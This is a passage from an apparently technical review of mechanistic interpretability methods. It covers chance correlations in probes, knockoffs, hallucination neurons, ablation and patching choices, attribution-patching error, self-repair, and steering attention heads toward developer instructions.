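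Both problems appear in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a neuroscience demonstration in which standard analyses found "emotion-related" activity in a dead fish. One of its experiments uses a BERT model with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about sentiment. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in the model's activations still correlated with sentiment at the conventional 5% significance level. Such correlations are expected when so many directions are tested, and correcting for the number of tests should remove them.

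A second experiment gave a result that such a correction would not remove. Probes trained on 1,000 sentences predicted sentiment from every layer of the trained BERT much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomly initialised copies. Presumably words like "awful" remain recognisable after passing through random layers. The probes should stay accurate on new reviews, which also contain such words, but their accuracy is not evidence that BERT computes sentiment. Comparing a trained network with random ones is a useful check here, but it cannot show that a model uses what it has learned to represent.

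### What statistical remedies can and cannot remove

**Data splitting** is the simplest remedy. The researcher ranks units on one set of prompts and recomputes their correlations on another. In the worked example, the cut-off of 0.4 kept about 14 causal neurons and 17 that correlated by chance. If the researcher then requires a correlation above 0.2, with the same sign, on 100 fresh prompts, nearly all of the 14 will pass and on average fewer than one of the 17 will. Splitting does not recover the 36 causal neurons that missed the first cut-off. It also does not remove an inert copy with a true correlation of 0.85, which would easily pass both rounds.

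**False-discovery-rate control** sets the cut-off so that the expected share of chance findings on the list stays below some level $q$. The common Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the number of units kept with the number that would pass by luck alone. With $q = 0.1$ and 100 prompts, the cut-off in the example is near 0.47 and the list contains only about five neurons, so the researcher avoids chance findings but misses about 45 causal neurons. With 1,000 prompts, the same rule keeps all 50 causal neurons, along with five or six chance findings. A false discovery here means a unit with no association with the label. An inert copy has an association, so it counts as a true discovery.

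**Bootstrap stability** measures whether the same units are selected when the researcher redraws the prompts, with replacement, from the original set. This is a weaker check on luck than a test on fresh prompts, because each redrawn set contains about 63% of the original prompts, including many of those that produced the chance correlation. A neuron that reached a correlation of 0.42 by chance will score around 0.42 in the redrawn sets as well, so it will pass a cut-off of 0.4 more often than not. On 100 fresh prompts, its chance of passing would again be 1 in 27,000.

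**Model-X knockoffs** are more elaborate. For every unit, the researcher generates an artificial twin, the knockoff, that correlates with the other units just as the original does. The twins are generated without using the labels, so they can add nothing to what the originals reveal about them. A single probe then receives all originals and twins, and each unit's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its twin's:

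$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A unit with nothing to add about the label is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it. The number of units with scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many of those above $t$ got there by luck. The researcher chooses the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Enkhbayar started with 32,768 sparse features at one layer, kept the 512 with the highest average activity on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, and tested which were associated with the reviews' sentiment. With $q = 0.1$, the method selected 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The rule allows this only if at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

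The results don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations, because the method limits false positives but not the number of real associations it misses. It also discards features that are informative but redundant given the rest. The limit on false positives is only approximate here, because Enkhbayar generated the twins as if the features followed a joint normal distribution. One of the three highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of sentences, and a normally distributed twin poorly imitates a feature that is zero on the other 95%.

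Unlike ranking units by their separate correlations, knockoffs can screen out an inert copy if its cause is also in the pool, as the regression does in the three-unit example. But Enkhbayar's pool contained 512 features from a single layer, so most possible causes were outside it. The labels also described the reviews, not Pythia's behavior, so a feature could register sentiment without affecting Pythia's output and still be among the 129. Enkhbayar acknowledges that association with the task doesn't imply causal importance and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

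### Are the hallucination neurons real?

Gao and colleagues' hallucination neurons are a good test case because Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection and examined it with five diagnostics. They used Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, with 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from web searches). Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers labelled a question faithful if all ten answers were right and hallucinated if none were, and dropped the rest. They then trained the same type of probe as Gao and colleagues and selected every neuron with a non-zero weight.

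The probes selected only two to nine neurons per model and dataset. Cavus and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random hallucinated example a higher score than a random faithful one, so guessing scores 0.5. With Gemma, the probe reached 0.811 on TriviaQA using nine neurons, 0.974 on BioASQ using eight, and 0.628 on NQ-Open using four. They write that the first two results exceed the original ones, but the results are not directly comparable because Gao and colleagues reported accuracy. Gao and colleagues' margins of 11 to 15 percentage points for Gemma were also over probes on random neurons, whereas Cavus and colleagues measure theirs from an AUROC of 0.5. Dropping the ambiguous questions also makes detection easier.

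The first three diagnostics concern the probe's tendency to keep one of two similar neurons and drop the other. Suppose the two have nearly identical activity and fitting the data requires a total weight of 1 on the pair. The probe's L1 penalty, on $\sum_i |w_i|$, is 1 whether the weights are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) or (0, 1), so small chance differences in the data determine which neuron is selected. An L2 penalty, on $\sum_i w_i^2$, would be 1, 0.5 and 1 respectively, so it favours sharing the weight equally.

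Cavus and colleagues therefore checked how many selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7, in either direction, with some neuron outside the set. They also repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples, and compared the selected set with the equally many top neurons of an L2 probe. Their thresholds for concern were more than 30% of neurons with such a partner, an average overlap below 0.7 between bootstrap selections (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either), and less than 50% agreement with the L2 probe. They describe these as rules of thumb. Gemma's neurons failed all three on every dataset:

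| Dataset | Neurons with a close partner outside the set | Overlap between bootstrap selections | Also in the L2 probe's top set |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (a repeat run) | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

An overlap of 0.47 means that two selections of ten neurons share only about six. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) found almost the same average overlap, 0.467, when they retrained such probes with different random seeds in 60 experiments on five other models.

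Despite this instability, the selected neurons probably carry a real signal. Gemma's selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ had four neurons in common, whereas two random sets of ten and eight neurons from a pool of 348,160 would share 0.0002 on average. Gemma and MedGemma also shared three neurons, even though the sets came from different datasets. And the probe trained on TriviaQA detected hallucinations on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.868. The signal is most likely spread over clusters of similar neurons, which would explain why the probe selects different ones each time. No neuron was in all three of Gemma's sets, however, so the selections partly depend on the dataset.

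Transfer was much poorer in Vaddi and Vaddi's experiments, where AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. Their six domains included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code. They counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, so AUROC may have dropped partly because the probes had to detect quite different kinds of error.

The remaining diagnostic is the layer-matched random control. Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons' activity to zero or doubled it, and measured the percentage of correct answers on 500 questions, averaged over five random seeds:

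| Model and dataset | Unaltered | Selected neurons at zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

They conclude that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. Their significance tests (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma) don't support that, because they compare zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged. In Gemma, zeroing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and zeroing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of about five questions in 500. In MedGemma, zeroing random neurons changed accuracy more than zeroing the selected ones did, though in the opposite direction.

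If these neurons caused hallucination, zeroing them should have raised accuracy, but both zeroing and doubling them lowered it. This looks more like mild general damage, which Cavus and colleagues say they cannot rule out because they didn't test the models' other abilities. Their automatic judge counts refusals as wrong, so some of the loss may also come from the model declining to answer instead of making something up.

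Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (*Readable but Not Controllable*, 2026) did compare selected with random neurons statistically, and with far more data. They ran three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on about 21,000 questions each, from four medical datasets. With that many questions, the largest chance correlation in a layer would be about 0.03. Their probes detected hallucination with AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.86, and these estimates barely changed under resampling. But altering the selected neurons shifted the models' output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0002 to 0.0096, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage after correction for multiple tests. In several combinations, the test set had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect.

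Differences in hallucination rate between the four datasets may partly explain why detection was so much easier than control. Meditron-7B, one of the medical models, hallucinated on 74% of the questions in one dataset and 5% in another. Ranking questions only by the hallucination rate of their dataset would give an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA-7B, close to the probe's 0.80 and 0.77. For the other two models, it would give 0.72 and 0.67, further below the probe's 0.81 and 0.86. Neurons that respond only to the style of a dataset could therefore score well in this ranking, and another 20,000 questions from the same four sources would not remove them.

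## What do causal rankings measure, and where do they go wrong?

Altering a neuron that responds only to a dataset's style doesn't change the model's answers, so a causal ranking would put that neuron near the bottom. But there are several ways to alter a unit, and the choice of method can change which units rank highest.

### Zero, average, random and contrasting values

Ablation and patching differ only in the value $v$ that replaces $a_i(x)$, the activity of unit $i$ on prompt $x$:

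$$v_{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad v_{\text{mean}} = \mathbb{E}[a_i], \qquad v_{\text{resample}} = a_i(\tilde{x}), \qquad v_{\text{patch}} = a_i(x')$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a randomly drawn prompt and $x'$ is a prompt chosen to contrast with $x$. The patching score is also called the indirect effect, because it measures only the part of the difference between $x$ and $x'$ that reaches the output through unit $i$.

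Suppose a model judges statements, and the measured behaviour $F$ is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Unit A has an activity of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, unit B has 2 and −2, and each simply adds its activity to $F$. If true and false statements are equally common, altering the units on a true statement has these effects:

| Alteration | Change in $F$ from altering A | Change in $F$ from altering B |
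|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −5 | −2 |
| Mean ablation | −1 | −2 |
| Resample ablation, on average | −1 | −2 |
| Patching from a false statement | −2 | −4 |

Zero ablation ranks A first and the other methods rank B first. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains this kind of difference by splitting activity into its average and the deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A's average of 4 is the same for every statement, so that average doesn't help the model tell true from false.

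### The gradient estimate and its cost

Altering the neurons in Gemma 3 4B one at a time on 300 prompts takes about 104 million runs of the model, or 12 days at 100 runs per second. Scoring each neuron at each token takes even more runs. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

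The gradient estimate, often called attribution patching, replaces these runs with a first-order prediction:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{x}$$

One backward pass, the calculation normally used to train a network, gives the derivative for every unit at once. Each pair of prompts therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many units there are, so 300 pairs take 600 forward and 300 backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, this takes 12 seconds in total at the same speed. Attention heads are few enough that actually ablating each one is often practical. With 1,024 heads and 300 prompts, this requires about 307,000 runs.

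The formula subtracts the old value from the new one. Some papers print the subtraction in reverse, which flips the sign of every score. If patching lowers a unit's activity from 3 to 1 and the derivative is 0.5, the estimated change is −1, so the behaviour should weaken. The reversed formula gives +1. For zero ablation, the new value is 0, and the estimate becomes $-a_i\,\partial F/\partial a_i$. The common score "gradient times activation" omits the minus sign, so units that support the behaviour get positive scores.

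Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate to make a shortlist and then patching the shortlisted units to measure their actual effects. This exposes units whose effects were overestimated, but it misses any that were left off the shortlist because their effects were underestimated. To check for these, they patch random subsets of the remaining units and use the results to bound how large a missed effect could be.

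### Need, transfer and steerability

Ablation tests whether the model's output on the current prompt depends on a unit. Patching tests whether the unit transmits the difference between two prompts to the output. Steering tests how the output changes when the unit's activation is raised or lowered, often beyond its usual range.

A unit can matter under one test and not another. If later layers rely on its activity as a constant offset, zero ablation will change the output but patching will not, because the activity is the same on both prompts. Most sparse features in a large dictionary are inactive on any given prompt. A feature that is inactive on both prompts scores zero under both tests, but activating it might change the output a great deal. Now suppose $F$ rises one-for-one with a unit's activity up to 2 and is flat beyond that. If the activity is 3, ablating the unit lowers $F$ by 2,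 but steering it upwards has no effect. A ranking by ablation may therefore be a poor way to choose units to steer, and in one experiment on attention heads it did no better than random selection.

The direction of patching matters too. Patching a unit from a false statement into a run on a true statement tests whether the unit is necessary for the model to answer "True". Patching from a true statement into a run on a false one tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two units is enough to make the model answer "True", patching one of them in the first direction changes nothing, because the other is still enough to produce that answer. Patching one of them in the second direction produces the full change. If the model needs both units, these results are reversed.

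Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these alterations on one scale. For a pair of contrasting prompts, let $m$ be the midpoint of the unit's two activities and $D = a_i(x') - a_i(x)$ the difference between them. Setting the activity to $v$ corresponds to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{D}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the contrast, and −1 swaps in the value from the other prompt. Doses below −1 overshoot that value, as strong steering does. In the example above, zero ablation is a dose of 0 for unit B but −4 for unit A, so a researcher who zeroes each unit and compares the results is comparing different doses. Zeroing A pushes it far past its value on false statements instead of neutralising its signal.

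Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference prompts are balanced, but it may not be for a particular pair. When the pair's two activities are close together, even a small offset from their midpoint is a large dose relative to the gap between them.

### Backup units

A unit that contributes a lot can look unimportant because other units compensate when it is removed. *Interpretability in the Wild* reported that when the heads that copy the name "Mary" to the output in GPT-2 small were ablated, backup heads did some of the copying. In *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), removing one attention layer of Chinchilla 7B led another to contribute more.

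Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the compensation by comparing a head's direct effect with the change in the right answer's logit when the head is ablated. The direct effect is the amount the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later layers. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. With complete compensation, the head's ablation score would be zero, the same as an inert unit's.

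This may be one reason so many heads look dispensable. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), an early study removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little to performance.

The score of 0.2 still correctly predicts the effect of ablating only that head. But concluding that the head does little in the intact model would be a mistake, as would leaving it out of a set that also contains its backup.

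Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offer a simpler explanation for much of the compensation than backup units that switch on after a removal. They argue that some units oppose the contributor all the time, and that this opposition falls away when the contributor is removed. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the right answer's score, and a later unit responds to that neuron by subtracting 2. Removing the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 1, even though no backup unit has switched on. The copy-suppressing head L10H7 in GPT-2 small behaves this way, because it has less to suppress once the heads that promote a word are removed.

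They tested this explanation on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge factual statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the verdict. (The researchers first noticed these neurons because their activity separated true from false statements most sharply, so here a correlational clue pointed to strong causes.) They then set these neurons to several doses and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. A unit that switches on in an emergency should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. A standing response should instead follow a straight line:

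$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the later unit's contribution, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and $\gamma_r$ is negative if the unit opposes the altered neurons. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units, and 52 of those 68 opposed the altered neurons. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

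The evidence is fairly good for this task, but narrow. The behaviour is a one-word verdict, the researchers picked units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth, and the line holds only within the natural range of activity. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule, and all seven were opposing units. The other three did not follow it, so there may be more than one form of compensation. Rushing and Nanda attribute part of the compensation to the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream, enlarging the remaining contributions when one is removed. In the four larger models, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu found that this step explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

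### Unnatural replacement values

If a unit's activity is always near 4, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training. The resulting damage comes partly from losing the unit's information and partly from the unfamiliar input.

How much the choice of ablation value matters depends on the units. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated a random half of the individual dimensions of attention-head outputs in several models. Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 48.0% with zero ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 51.3% when each dimension was set to its most common value. These results are close because most of the dimensions have activations centred near zero. The choice could matter much more for the minority that do not.

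Resampling did far more damage, lowering accuracy to between 17.9% and 27.0%. The replacement values came from random characters, random tokens or unrelated generated text, so they carried information about the wrong text. A resampling score therefore partly measures the damage done by this misleading information. Values taken from prompts for the same task would probably do less damage.

The choice between zero and the average may hardly matter for units with very large effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score dropped by 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation, compared with 6% for five random heads. *Thinking Sparks!*, however, reports that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore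 relies on zero ablation, but treats a large drop only as evidence that the model performs worse when the heads are completely removed.

### Where gradients mislead

The gradient describes what happens when a unit's activity changes very slightly, but patching can change it a lot. For a change $\delta$ in the activity, the true effect is

$$\Delta = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta + \text{higher-order terms}$$

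where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient estimate keeps only the first term.

The estimate can fail badly when a head's attention is saturated, with nearly all its weight already on one token. When two tokens compete, the weight on one of them is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between their attention scores. At $z=6$, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is 0.0025. If patching changes $z$ to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.02. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model.

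They also describe a failure caused by cancellation. Suppose a unit's direct effect is 1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the second part is 10% too large in magnitude, it becomes −0.99 and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, so that the two parts don't always cancel. Averaging over many prompts also helps, because close cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

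*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023), an early comparison, measured both estimated and real patching effects for the connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large on average. They still beat a slower automated method at finding circuits, so a ranking can be useful even if the individual scores are inaccurate.

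*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error varied widely by task. In Llama 3.1 8B, the error was 20% when the model had to pick the right name in a sentence and 53% when it had to recall a fact.

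Such errors can change which units a researcher selects. Attention head L4H11 in GPT-2 small ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the gradient estimate, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher using the estimate to select the top 20 heads would have missed L4H11 but found the other 19 heads in the true top 20.

Adding the second-order term moved L4H11 up to 12th. It reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations, but in the remaining one the changes in activity were so large that the error rose from 22% to 47%. Dividing the change into five smaller steps brought that error down to 18%. Integrated gradients, which *SAGE* (2024) describes as a remedy for vanishing gradients, similarly averages the gradient at several points between the old and new activities. Applying it to each head separately would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task in the larger models.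 Neither remedy removes the error completely. For factual recall in Llama 3.1 8B, the five-step correction only lowered the error from 53% to 49%.

More prompts don't necessarily help either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the gradient estimate for a component is often wrong in the same direction across prompts, so averaging doesn't remove the error. To correct for this, they actually patched some heads on a few prompts, calculated how far off each estimate was, and added the average error back to the estimates for new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. But on the name task it increased the error by 52% in one of them, so the correction needs checking on each new task.

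### Interactions and sampling error

Every method so far scores units one at a time. If a researcher patches units $i$ and $j$ together, the combined effect is approximately

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \Delta_i + \Delta_j + \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

and neither single-unit score includes the last term. Two units that back each other up may both score zero even though removing them together destroys the behaviour. With 1,000 heads there are nearly 500,000 pairs to test, so researchers usually measure interactions only after they have narrowed down the candidates. The effect of altering larger sets can depart further from the sum of single-unit scores.

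Causal scores also vary with the choice of prompts. If a unit's effect has a standard deviation of $s_i$ across $n$ independent prompts, its average effect has a standard error of $s_i/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose 1,000 heads each help on some prompts and hurt on others, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 0.1, and the highest score among the heads will typically be about 0.3 by chance.

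This is a milder problem than chance correlation, because a unit with no downstream effect can't rank highly by luck. Altering such a unit leaves the logits unchanged on every prompt, so its score is zero with 10 prompts or 10,000. This advantage disappears if researchers score randomly sampled text instead of logits, since two runs can then differ even when no unit has been altered.

Exact measurements on a few prompts can give worse estimates of average effects than approximations do. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang used a small set of real patching results directly to estimate average effects, the error was 6 to 15 times as large as when they used the same results to correct gradient estimates.

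### An audit of head ablations

A researcher can also ablate the wrong thing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, came across this problem in existing code and tested its consequences in GPT-2 small. Each attention layer of this model has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix:

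$$\text{output} = W_O\,[h_1; h_2; \ldots; h_{12}]$$

The correct way to ablate the third head is to set $h_3$ to zero before the multiplication. The faulty code instead set the third block of 64 numbers in the output to zero. The matrix had already mixed the heads together, so the edit removed a little of every head's contribution and left most of the third head's in place. The code ran without an error and changed the model's predictions, so the mistake was easy to miss.

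Huang scored all 144 heads with both versions on a copying task. The model received four words followed by the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.057, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads. To catch the error, one can ablate a single head and check that its entries in the input to $W_O$ are zero and that all the others are unchanged.

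The rest of the audit used the correct version. Huang picked the five highest-scoring heads on 100 examples and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about 34%. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random draws of either kind had as large an average effect as the selected heads. The ranking was also stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data.

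Accuracy would have been a misleading measure. GPT-2 small got 0% of a set of simple addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy, and the five copying heads would have seemed irrelevant to addition. Yet ablating them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27 on average. On the copying task the model scored 99.5%, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing many answers.

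The drop on addition also raises doubts that these heads are specific to copying. Their effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but 7.8% of random draws of heads showed a difference at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the share of random draws that matched it rose to 27.4%. The selected heads clearly matter for copying, but some of the damage may be general. In DistilGPT2, the effect did seem specific (p = 0.001). Huang used only zero ablation, so part of the damage in either model could come from zero being an unnatural value for a head's output.

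### Choosing heads to enforce system prompts

Approximate scores can still be good enough to guide an edit. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts in which the developer's instruction conflicts with the user's, as when one says "answer in English" and the other says "answer in French". The model is supposed to follow the developer. In selected heads, the researchers multiplied the vectors that carry information from the developer's instruction by 3.5 and those from the user's instruction by 0.25.

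They selected heads by direct logit attribution, which measures how much each head adds directly to the logit of the first answer token. For head $h$ and prompt token $t$, this is

$$c_{h,t} = r_y^\top W_{O,h}\,(\alpha_{h,t}\,v_{h,t})$$

where $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the attention weight on the token, $v_{h,t}$ is the vector the head reads from it, $W_{O,h}$ is the head's part of the output matrix, and $r_y$ is the direction that raises the logit of answer token $y$. The method selects a head if the user's instruction contributes more through it than the developer's does. It needs only one forward pass, but it ignores everything that later layers do with the head's output. Gradient times activation includes those later effects, at least to first order.

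The researchers compared both scores with other selections in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the average over four versions of the task, along with the share of outputs that collapsed into repetition.

| Heads edited | Developer's instruction followed | Outputs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | not reported |
| Chosen by direct logit attribution | 82.0% | 0.02% |
| Chosen by gradient times activation | 82.4% | 0.02% |
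| All heads | 83.0% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 61.6% | 0.35% |
| Only those that direct logit attribution rejected | 9.8% | 0.38% |

In the last row, editing the rejected heads achieved almost nothing and still caused more collapses than editing the selected ones, so the score did separate useful heads from useless ones. The result for the random half is less surprising, since a random half should contain about half of the useful heads. Editing every head worked slightly better than either selection, so the main benefit of choosing heads was fewer side effects.

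Zeng and colleagues say that direct logit attribution matched or beat every alternative, but gradient times activation was slightly ahead in three of the four versions. The difference is small enough that direct logit attribution, which takes less compute, seems sufficient here. That may be because the edit aims to change the model's output from the first token onwards, and the selected heads contribute directly to that token. Direct logit attribution would be a poor choice for finding units that act only through later layers. For instance, a neuron active at an earlier token has no direct effect on the answer's first token, even if the answer depends heavily on that neuron.

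## Can activation data predict what altering a sparse feature will do?

Direct logit attribution and the gradient estimate both use the model's weights to work out how a unit affects the output. Correlational scores use only recorded activations and outputs. Researchers who edit sparse features often choose them from such recordings, either because a feature's activity correlates with the behaviour, as in CorrSteer, or because the passages that activate it share a theme. Guo and colleagues worked out what one can in principle infer from recordings about the effect of an edit, then measured the error of recording-based predictions in four models.

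### Directions the prompts never vary

Let $H$ be the activations on a prompt and $F(H)$ the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds some vector $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, while ablation subtracts whatever the feature contributed on that particular prompt. Guo and colleagues want to know the gradient estimate of the effect, averaged over prompts:

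$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Suppose a researcher has recordings from two prompts, with activations (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the output was 0 on the first and 2 on the second. Many functions fit these recordings, including

$$F_t(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + t\,x_2$$

for any value of $t$, because $x_2$ is zero on both prompts. But adding 1 to $x_2$ changes the output by $t$, which could be 5, 0 or −5. The recordings are identical in all three cases, so no statistic computed from them can tell the researcher which is true.

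Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalises this example. Let $V$ contain every direction in which the activations differ between natural prompts. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$, pick one prompt with activations $x_1$, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every natural prompt, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ produce the same recordings. But the effect of the edit differs by $\bar{u}^\top\zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If any part of $\bar{u}$ lies outside $V$, $\zeta$ can be chosen to give both the actual effect and its gradient estimate any size and either sign. Correlations, differences of means, probe coefficients and anything else that depends only on the recordings therefore cannot determine the effect's size or sign in this case.

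In Guo and colleagues' experiments, almost all of each steering edit lay outside $V$, with a median share of at least 99.94% in all four models. They compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length in tokens, because a probe trained on all of a task's prompts would mostly learn to distinguish answers and lengths. No such group contained more than 11 prompts, so $V$ had at most 10 dimensions, whereas the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 at every token.

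With groups this small, that result was nearly inevitable. More varied prompts would cover more directions, and the proposition would not apply if natural activations varied in every direction. With enough recordings, a researcher could then in principle reconstruct $F$ around the natural activations and calculate its slope, though a simple correlation still would not give the right answer. The proposition also allows $F$ to be almost any smooth function, whereas training may produce networks in which activity and effect are usually correlated. The proposition therefore rules out a guarantee that recordings will predict the effect of altering a feature, but they could still be a good guide in practice.

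### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

Guo and colleagues predict how much an ablation will change the output by fitting a straight line relating the output to the feature's activity, then multiplying the line's slope by the average change in activity. If the log-probability rises by 0.2 per unit of activity and ablation lowers the activity by 3 on average, the predicted change $\rho$ is −0.6. A correlation does not give this prediction by itself, although for a single feature it is the same slope in different units. The difference of means is also this slope in different units when the target is a yes-or-no label.

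Their Theorem 1 splits the gap between this prediction and the gradient estimate into three terms:

$$\rho(\Delta) - \alpha(\Delta) = s + c - e$$

Here $s$ comes from curvature (the paper calls it the Stein residual), $c$ from omitted variables, and $e$ from covariance between the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it. For each term, the paper gives a small example in which the other two are zero.

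**Curvature.** A feature's activity $x$ is −1 or 1 equally often, and the output is $F = x^3$. The output equals $x$ at both points, so the probe's fitted line has a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is $3x^2$, which is 3 at both points. If steering adds 1 to the activity, the probe predicts that the output will change by 1, while the gradient estimate is 3.

**Omitted variables.** Suppose two features always have the same activity, but only the second affects the output. A probe on the first has a slope of 1 even though altering that feature does nothing, as in the earlier example of the unread copy. In a language model, the omitted variable can also be the same feature at another token. If a probe uses only the feature's activity at the last token of the prompt, and the feature is active only at earlier tokens, the probe predicts that ablating the feature will change nothing.

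**Covariance.** A probe's prediction can differ from the gradient estimate when the model is most sensitive on the prompts where ablation removes the most activity. Suppose a feature's activity $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often, and $F = x^2/4$. The fitted slope is 0.5 and ablation lowers the activity by 1 on average, so the probe predicts a change of −0.5. The gradient is $x/2$, so the gradient estimates are 0 and −2 on the two kinds of prompt, or −1 on average. Steering with a fixed vector avoids this discrepancy because the edit is the same on every prompt.

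In the covariance example, the probe predicts the average effect correctly. Setting the activity to zero changes the output by 0 on half the prompts and by −1 on the others, an average of −0.5. The gradient estimate is double the real effect because the edit is too large for a first-order prediction. The theorem gives the exact distance between the probe's prediction and the gradient estimate, but a separate test is needed to determine whether the gradient estimate is closer to the real effect.

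### The gap in four models

Guo and colleagues ran that test on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with a sparse autoencoder at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included recalling capital cities, completing antonyms, adding numbers and picking the right name in a sentence. They selected features using 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of altering those features using 1,755 others. They chose most of the features with FDFI, an importance test that uses only recorded activations but accounts for correlations between features.

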